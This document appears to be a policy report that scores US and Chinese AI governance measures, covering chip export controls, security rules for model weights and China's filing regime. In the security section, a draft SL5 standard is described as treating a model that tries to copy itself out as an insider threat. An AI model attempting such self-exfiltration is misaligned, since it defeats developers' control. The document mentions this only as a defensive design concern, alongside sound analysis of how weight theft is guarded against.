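| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block other licences; restrict remote access | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Yes |
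| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment within 150 days; require US permission to service restricted machines in China | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department powers over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | No, though the AI Overwatch text covers some of the same ground |

The scandal helped these bills but didn't create them. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to put three of them into the defence act, four months before Jensen Huang resigned. The House passed its version of the act that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That vote is poor evidence of support for chip controls, because it was largely along party lines and concerned a trillion-dollar bill. In September Nvidia and AMD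 were lobbying the White House to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

This approach had worked for Nvidia before. In 2025, with White House support, it got negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the act and now champions AI Overwatch, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

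This time the last obstacle was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December he endorsed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence act. The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that the final text was still to come. By early December, three of the four bills were due to go into the act, but none was law. Trump could still object, though Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested he might have to bargain.

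Negotiators had already softened one clause of the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have stopped companies like the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new version requires them to ask for permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

Nvidia has also changed its public position. Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that the company expanded its export-control programme on 30 November, days before Huang was due to testify. Cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips will have to install software that lets Nvidia track the chips for government audits. The Chip Security Act would require something similar, so Nvidia has less reason to fight the bill than it did in September.

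Governments or companies can track a chip by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip that should be in Singapore but can't answer a server there in time has probably moved. The method doesn't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't address renting.

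### Arguments for and against

Supporters of controls point out that chips are physical objects that officials can count, and that only a few companies can make advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy a model file. According to a New York Times report that Talking Points Memo cites, the Chinese military has openly sought Nvidia chips since 2019. BIS says rented computing could help develop weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. American officials also want to keep a lead in AI, which is the main aim of the race plans.

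Talking Points Memo also cites small Nvidia computers that Ukrainian investigators found in Russian drones and a cruise missile. This is a weaker argument for controls on data-centre chips. Nvidia says it did not sell those devices in Russia and that buyers could find them on resale markets, so licensing large AI chips would have made no difference.

Huang's main objections are that shutting Nvidia out of China gives the market to Chinese chipmakers, whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's can, and that worries about military use are overblown. Nvidia gains from selling more chips, but his first objection could still be right, because a Chinese chipmaker with guaranteed customers has more money to improve its next chip. If Chinese chips improve quickly enough, the United States loses both the sales and the ability to cut off China's supply.

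Controls also burden countries they don't target. A Brazilian or Malaysian data centre now needs permission to buy chips that an American-owned competitor in the same country can get by filing reports. Narayanan and Kapoor object that any delay from controls would be short, so they would rather put the effort into resilience.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

In a letter on 12 November, senators cited estimates that Chinese frontier models are six to nine months behind American ones. CAISI's July estimate for GLM-5.2 was similar, at about six months. These figures don't show whether the controls work, because nobody can observe how far behind China would be if it had been able to buy chips freely. Other factors also affect the gap. Chinese companies have less money to spend on training than the largest American ones, and they can learn from the outputs of American models.

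Supporters and critics of the controls both cite DeepSeek. Its V3 model was competitive with leading American models when it came out in December 2024, though DeepSeek had trained it on a few thousand H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules. That suggests skilled engineers can make up for much of the shortage of advanced chips. But the 2022 rule allowed the H800, so V3 is also partly evidence of a badly drafted control. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

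Buyers' behaviour is better evidence that the controls have had some effect. Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to have applied to sell 3.4 million chips if Chinese customers were content with domestic ones, though exporters may have asked for more than they expected to get. In November Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity abroad before Washington tightened the rules. People who rush to get something before a ban usually can't replace it easily. This shows that the controls make computing scarcer or more expensive for Chinese companies, but not how much worse their models are as a result.

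The period of looser controls could have tested their effect, but so few H200s arrived that China's chip supply hardly changed. Comparing the best models may also miss the controls' main effect, because a company that can train one good model on limited chips may still lack enough chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

Whether a delay of six to nine months justifies the controls depends on the plan. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two would be decisive, so this delay is too short for his purposes. The diffusion camp expected a control to last about six to nine months and sees little value in a delay of that length.

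### What each camp wants controls for

The AI Overwatch Act and the November rule directly serve the race camp's aim of keeping chips from China. The Chip Security Act is the closest match for the deterrence camp, which worries more about terrorists and smugglers. The halt camp's draft treaty needs an inventory of the world's chips and China's help with enforcement. A ban aimed at China gives it a reason to build a separate supply chain, which would make the inventory harder to compile. Plan A has a similar difficulty, which may be why its team is undecided.

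None of these purposes explains the H20 and H200 deals, in which the government let China buy chips in return for part of the revenue. Three camps had endorsed export controls by the summer of 2025, but the administration loosened them anyway. The tightening of late 2026 followed a spy scandal and months of work by members of Congress who wanted to compete with China. Officials cited national security as the reason for the controls throughout, even when they relaxed them, so a measure can suit security agencies and still depend on what the president wants from a trade deal.

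### Scores

The table covers only the US federal government, because American rules decide whether Nvidia and AMD can sell their chips to China.

| Measure | Camps for / against | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 5 Dec 2026 | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sellers need permission to export | 3 / 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | In force since October 2022 |
| BIS presumes it will refuse H200-class chips to China | Not coded | 2 | 2 | 0 | Reversed in January 2026 |
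| Worldwide licensing under the AI Diffusion Rule | Not coded | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reversed: issued in January 2025, dropped in May |
| Overseas data centres need permission to serve Chinese companies at scale | Not coded | ? | ? | 2 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Sellers track where exported chips are | Not coded | 0 | 1 | 1 | Original demand, from two camps: a government register of chips; stalled |
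| A statute bans sales of the best chips to China | Not coded | 0 | 0 | 1 | In the leaders' deal for the defence act; stalled |

The first row leaves out most of the history. Selling an H200 to China required a licence on all three dates, but the chance of getting one rose from almost nothing to about one in four and may soon change again. The row also scores 2 however a coder treats the diffusion camp. If the camp's softer position of May 2026 replaces its original objection, export controls become a shared measure, but governments had adopted them before the plans agreed on them.

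The score of 2 for the presumption of denial in December 2025 is open to dispute, because Trump had already announced the H200 sales and BIS had begun to approve them. The score is based on the written policy, which BIS changed in January. The last two rows are marked "stalled" because neither measure was in force on 5 December, though the word is an odd fit because Congress could pass both within weeks.

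## Security requirements for AI companies

Chip controls matter less if a rival can steal a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. Plans from three camps call for developers to protect their model weights from theft, and none of the coded plans opposes this. Security agencies also have reason to support the measure, since the most likely thieves include foreign spies. Yet as of early December 2026, the United States had no public federal rule requiring frontier developers to meet a security standard.

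### What needs protecting, and from whom

A model's weights are the most obvious target for theft. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, notes that they contain the results of all the computing, data and research that went into the model. A thief needs little else, because running the model costs a fraction of a cent per thousand words or so. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could strip them out and pass on an unrestricted copy.

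Large model files are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. A two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying would take about 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. But a busy data centre has to send answers to customers over the same connection, so the limit can't always be that low. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and how much they would disrupt normal use.

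Training methods are harder to protect than model weights because people carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that a few lines of code or a short conversation can reveal a method. The plans also disagree about whether companies should keep their methods secret, so the shared measure covers only weights.

Unreleased models need protection too. Rosen and O'Brien write in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that companies often use their most capable models internally long before release. A rival that stole one of these models could use it to speed up its own research.

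The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one earlier case in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. RAND also warns that most operations by capable states go undiscovered for years, so the lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### RAND's five security levels

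RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government officials, and defined five security levels based on the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Staff log in with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
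| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits how fast data can leave weight storage |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not serving customers stay on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from security agencies.

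No newer scale has replaced these levels, but two documents have extended them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five-step approach to training methods in July 2026. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of detailed requirements for the top level. The draft's threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

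The SL5 draft puts the most sensitive model weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code can run there. The draft is aimed mainly at a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model may be worth more to use internally than to sell. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific defences against that for later versions.

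### What governments have required

| Measure | What it does | Does it bind frontier developers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Tells US agencies to track foreign threats to AI companies and warn developers | No |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Requires adequate cybersecurity for the largest models and the buildings that house them | Yes |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Explains how to meet that duty | Only those that sign |
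| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Makes large developers publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | Yes, to their own plans |
| US defence act, Section 1513, December 2025 | Tells the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys | Only suppliers, once it is in their contracts |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Tells US agencies to secure their own AI and help willing companies | No |
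| Illinois's SB 315, signed July 2026 | Makes large developers guard weights against theft and tampering from January 2027 | Yes |

The EU has gone furthest. A company that signs its code of practice must name the attackers it is defending against, including insiders and outside criminals, and choose protections to match. The code's examples include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every device that holds them and vetting staff who have access. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The final text dropped that level but covers much the same attackers. It exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

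California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that describes weak protections and keeps to them complies. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection. Illinois seems stricter than California because its law requires safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Lisa Nee in IAPP's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

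The two US memorandums mostly give orders to government agencies. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) made foreign spying on American AI companies an intelligence priority. President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". Agencies may share intelligence, help vet staff, stage mock attacks and help secure data centres. Another section orders baseline security practices for AI in the military and intelligence agencies. These practices can apply to companies only through their government contracts.

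NSPM-11 also calls on the partnerships to protect American models from distillation by rivals. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* links this to an April White House warning that Chinese laboratories had sent millions of queries to American models. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because a rival can collect a model's answers as an ordinary customer. Companies have to spot suspicious accounts and limit their queries. A House bill from October would have NIST write guidance on the problem, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

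Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act comes closest to a binding federal standard. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that the Pentagon must put the section's framework into its contracting rules and its cybersecurity certification programme for suppliers. RAND's SL3 already relies on that programme's top level, so the framework could end up near SL3. But it covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires, so a company could keep a stronger model for its own research outside the rules. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) records that Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh costs against benefits.

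Executive Order 14409 includes security terms that protect the companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that when a developer lends the government a model for testing, the government's access is subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk protections.

### Why there is still no federal standard

Recent proposals suggest that the gap is real. On 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should stop treating laboratory security as "a private business decision". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from the same month, says that there is no agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk and that developers write their own.

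The burden of strict security partly explains the lack of a federal requirement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels to require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their rules might make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. But these burdens don't explain why there is no federal minimum at SL2, which the experts agreed on and many organisations already partly meet. A minimum that low would change little, so SL3 is probably the lowest level worth requiring.

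Companies worry more about slower research than about the cost of guards and buildings. Suppose, for illustration, that strict security slows a company's research by a quarter. After a year, it would have lost three months of its lead over a competitor that had not tightened its security. If a rule slowed both equally, neither would lose ground to the other, so a company that wants better security has some reason to welcome a rule. Both would still lose three months to a foreign rival, unless that rival had been relying on stealing from them.

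Export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline in June 2026. The controls covered even foreign staff working for Anthropic inside the United States, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, and Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The trigger was a way around the models' safeguards, not theft. Still, the episode shows that sudden access rules can be disruptive and that officials already have legal tools for controlling who can use a model.

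Some requirements may be secret. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, and the framework under Executive Order 14409 was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Agencies could have privately agreed on detailed security terms with individual companies. But such requirements don't have to be secret, since the Pentagon publishes the cybersecurity rules its contractors must follow. Secrecy better explains why outsiders can't judge the partnerships than why Congress hasn't passed a law.

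Companies' preference for voluntary help fits the record better. They can't reach the highest security levels alone, because they lack the state's powers to vet staff and its knowledge of foreign spies. NSPM-11 offers much of that help without requiring anything in return. The SL5 Task Force likewise wants to give companies the option of SL5, and lets them decide when to use it. Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief contributed to its work, though the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for some binding federal safety rules, and neither is on record as opposing a rule on weights.

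There has also been little outside pressure. Mythos prompted an order on cyberattacks, and the Megaspeed case helped the chip bills, but no confirmed theft of model weights has prompted similar action on security. In September 2026 a coalition that included the CAIS Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards set by government, independent evaluations and protection for state laws. ARI (2026) signed and published the letter, which lists whistleblowers and children's chatbots as further priorities but doesn't mention weights. People can all support a measure that none of them considers a top priority, and the coding table doesn't record how much priority each plan gives a measure.

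There is also a reasonable argument against a fixed standard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for mandatory transparency instead, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A checklist of defences could quickly go out of date, and a company might follow it and still be insecure. The EU code partly avoids this problem by asking companies to specify which attackers they are defending against and to adjust their defences as models improve.

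### How far companies say they have got

Companies publish their security targets more readily than their results. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put its "ASL-3" protections in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers these protections should stop: criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. This target is close to RAND's SL3. The list leaves out states that design new attacks, and Anthropic said it expected to need stronger security for later models.

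Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale directly and recommended up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but the recommendation doesn't show what security the company has in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some other developers had made no public security commitments. The SL5 Task Force's lead said in a talk for the research group FAR.AI that AI labs' current security levels are not public.

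No company appears to claim that it has reached SL5. As of March 2026, the task force aimed to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then switch to it within six months. It published the slowest items first, such as secure buildings and chips with new security features, because companies have to order them years ahead.

### Scores

Three camps endorse the first measure. The other two were not coded.

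| Measure | Jurisdiction | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 5 Dec 2026 | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers protect model weights from theft | US federal | 1 | 1 | 1 | Voluntary commitments from 2023, then partnerships with willing companies |
| | US states | 0 | 0 | 3 | Illinois; takes effect in January 2027 |
| | European Union | 3 | 3 | 3 | Duty has applied since August 2025 |
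| | Britain | 1 | 1 | 1 | Voluntary commitments announced with South Korea in 2024 |
| Pentagon suppliers meet an AI security standard | US federal | 0 | 1 | ? | Congress ordered the framework; unclear whether contracts include it yet |
| Agencies help willing companies protect their models | US federal | 2 | 2 | 2 | NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 without a gap |

The state scores are the easiest to dispute. California gets a 0 for 2025 because SB 53 requires companies to follow a security plan but doesn't specify what the plan must achieve. A reader who thinks that is enough would give the states a 3 a year earlier. Illinois based its law on the same template, and if its clause on model weights requires only that companies follow their own plans, it should get the same score as California.

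## What China adopted

The coded plans were written in English, mostly for readers in Washington and London. A Chinese ministry that adopts one of their measures therefore probably has its own reasons, which makes China a useful test. China also acted early, with rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023, ten months before the first coded plan appeared.

| Step | Date | Whom it binds | What it covers |
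| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interim measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the mainland public | Content, training data, security assessment, filing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Nobody | A list of risks and countermeasures |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Nobody | Talks with foreign institutes; advice to the government |
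| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Generative AI services and the platforms that carry their output | Visible labels and hidden markers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Nobody | More detail on weapons and open models; a way to grade risks |
| Safety standard for generative AI | November 2025 | Formally nobody; in practice, companies that file | Tests of training data and answers |
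| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Mostly the state, as far as AI is concerned | Support for AI and oversight of its risks |
| Rules for human-like AI services | 2026 | Companies that offer them | Chatbots that imitate human company |

### The filing duty

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply only to services for the public, so companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public are exempt. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", which rules out, among other things, calls to overthrow the socialist system. They must also use lawful training data, label generated images and video, and report illegal content to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration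 of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A provider that refuses to correct a breach can lose the right to operate the service.

The filing duty depends on who uses a model, regardless of how much computing went into it. A company that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and kept it for internal research would not have to file, but a start-up that put a chatbot online using its own small model would.

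On paper the filing clause repeats a duty that recommendation services have had since 2022, when companies had ten working days after launch to submit their details. In practice the CAC made it much stricter for chatbots. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The company files its algorithm, which is mostly a formality.
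2. For a public service, it then submits a safety self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, among other documents.
3. It gives officials test accounts, and they or their contractors question the model before launch.
4. If the answers don't satisfy the officials, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
5. The CAC publishes the names of the services that get through.

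The lawyers disagreed about some details, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests, but the two-part structure has lasted. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still describe a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's account better fits companies launching their own models, because officials can keep those services offline. Zhang's better fits apps that call a model someone else has already filed, since these only have to register locally.

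The CAC had accepted 190 filings by August 2024. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the total reached 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 from that year. The regulator's notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 locally registered apps. The monthly average of new filings rose from about 37 in 2025 to about 50 in the first ten months of 2026. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside it knows how many companies gave up.

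### What a model has to pass

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out how to assess a service. It is formally a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support filing. They included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, whose own services are subject to the assessment.

A provider needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing to talk about China.

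Of the 31 risks, 17 concern political content or discrimination. Each of these needs at least 50 questions, or 850 in total, while the other 14 need only 20 each. On the overall rate alone, a model could give risky answers to 200 of 2,000 questions and pass. Failing all 20 questions on one of the other 14 risks would lower a model's score by only one percentage point.

The 31 risks do not include help with building weapons or loss of human control. A 2024 version of the committee's requirements mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that a later draft dropped the reference. CSET, which translated the final standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard.

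### Catastrophic risks, in documents that bind nobody

The risks that worry the halt and deterrence camps appear in a different set of documents. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards, matched types of risk with technical and managerial countermeasures in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the v1.0 framework worked more like a declaration of goals.

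Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 and is more specific. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it, including terrorists learning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI. Its countermeasures include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training sets and building "circuit breakers" that let people stop a system in an emergency. The framework says little about open-weight models beyond calling for better assessment of how their flaws spread. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, described the new aim as keeping the technology under human control, according to China Daily (2025).

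Sheehan and Singer expect parts of the framework to become binding faster than similar American guidance would. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards were in effect within nine months of that draft. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale.

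Labelling is the clearest case so far of guidance becoming a requirement. Since September 2025, services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in the files, and platforms have had to check for them. In February 2026 the CAC was cracking down on false information spread without AI labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

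### An institute that doesn't test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China in international discussions, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Its leaders present it abroad as China's version of the British and American institutes, but as of mid-2025 it showed few signs of testing frontier models. It is a network of existing bodies with its listed address at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its exact relationship to the government is unclear.

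Singer and colleagues report that some of its members do test AI models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their evaluations cover risks ranging from outputs that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality is sometimes unclear. So China has testing expertise, but it is in research centres and the CAC's filing process.

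### The law that hasn't arrived

China brought AI into a major national statute when the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The January issue of 植德律师事务所's digest calls it a foundation for AI governance. The AI article commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, but gives developers no new duties.

The State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plan in 2023. On 4 November 2026, 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national AI law. The day before, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, had promised to speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" one, along with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

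周 reported in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (2026) that the agency will push companies to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities. It also plans regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products with more room for error. In 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang linked the subject to this year's AI security incidents around the world and called for countries to share vulnerability notices. The agency gave no date and published no draft.

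Standards have moved faster than legislation. The industry ministry counted nearly 200 key AI standards in August, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). China has also led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of which cover particular applications, such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). These totals are good evidence of China's industrial ambitions but provide very little information about frontier safety.

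### Which shared measures are missing

The most obvious gap is in published company safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers, three of them Chinese: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. For those three, the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records "No safety framework publicly found". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none from mainland China. In Seoul in 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had signed the international pledge to publish a safety framework.

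The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the companies. With Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, it published a framework that calls for testing models for extreme risks before release.

China doesn't require companies to report large training runs either. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) says that a TC260 framework has a tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP. Officials can use the tier to identify which systems to worry about, but the framework is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to notify them.

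China adopted three measures independently of the plans: filing requirements for public chatbots, political limits on the chatbots' answers, and labels for AI-generated content. The coding table has no row for any of them.

### How much do Chinese and American documents overlap?

Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including company papers. They labeled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and two authors then judged how closely the two countries matched on each topic.

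| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Bias, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity and others | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarking, evaluations |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure, risk assessments, liability, controls on inputs such as chips |

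The result fits poorly with the idea that shared measures spread easily. Disclosure is in the weak group although three camps endorse it, and registration is in the moderate group although it divides the camps. Protecting model weights does better because the paper found concern about theft in both countries.

Some of the moderate matches are also similar mainly in wording. Biden's reporting duty and China's filing duty are counted as the same kind of policy, though compute triggered the first and public influence triggers the second. CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals but put the topic under "content security" with gambling and pornography, while American evaluators test whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than a search engine does. Several of these pairs would get a W under the rules for coding the plans.

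The sample is also lopsided, with 13 Chinese company documents and only three American ones. The authors used no formal measure of agreement between coders. Still, they read the Chinese texts in the original and reported weak overlap where they found it.

### Why China adopted what it did

GCSP's article, first published in Forbes, argues that the major powers are independently converging on the same few catastrophic risks. The second safety framework supports this, since it covers weapons and loss of control, which would worry any government. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* also found convergence in the US and Chinese plans of July 2025, but there both countries ranked safety well below economic growth. Washington had moved safety down its priorities, while Beijing had slowly moved it up. If shared fear of catastrophe were driving Chinese policy, China's binding rules should reflect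 it, and so far they barely do.

Borrowing best explains the association. Chinese scientists attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, saw Britain and America set up institutes, and then built a counterpart that could talk to them. Singer and colleagues treat this as an example of safety ideas spreading between political systems without a treaty. But the ideas came more from summits and foreign governments than from the plans, and two of the four representative plans appeared only after the association's launch. China may also have borrowed on a smaller scale. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* suggests that the EU's draft AI Act inspired a Chinese exemption for research, though this is a guess based on similar wording.

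Most of the binding rules stem from the government's wish to control information. Zou and Zhang single out the safety of information content among the aims of the 2023 measures, and Sheehan and Singer call politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. The filing duty grew out of rules for recommendation algorithms that predate ChatGPT, and it applies to services that can influence public opinion. A government mainly worried about bioweapons would have chosen a different trigger for the duty, and probably different test questions.

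China could later use its review system for other purposes. Officials already get access to models before launch and can hold them back, which neither the British nor the American institute can do. Adding weapons questions to the test bank would require revising the standard but not passing a new law.

### Scores

| Measure | Camps | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 5 Dec 2026 | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
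| Developers publish how they manage serious risks | 3 | 0 | 0 | ? | Planning agency wants companies to disclose risks; unclear whether that includes how they manage them |
| Developers protect model weights from theft | 3 | ? | ? | ? | Providers must separate training systems from live ones; the standard doesn't mention weights |
| Government builds the expertise to test frontier models | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | CAC tests and state research centres |
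| The law protects whistleblowers at AI companies | 3 | ? | ? | ? | The 2023 measures let users complain but don't mention employees |
| Independent auditors examine frontier models | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Providers may use an outside assessor |
| Developers report serious incidents | 2 | ? | ? | 1 | Planning agency announced in November 2026 that it would push companies to report |
| Developers report large training runs to government | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Filing depends on public use, not compute |
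| Public AI services pass an assessment and file | Not coded | 2 | 2 | 2 | In force since August 2023 |
| AI-generated content carries labels | Not coded | 2 | 2 | 2 | Images and video at first; wider since September 2025 |
| A comprehensive national AI law | Not coded | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stalled |

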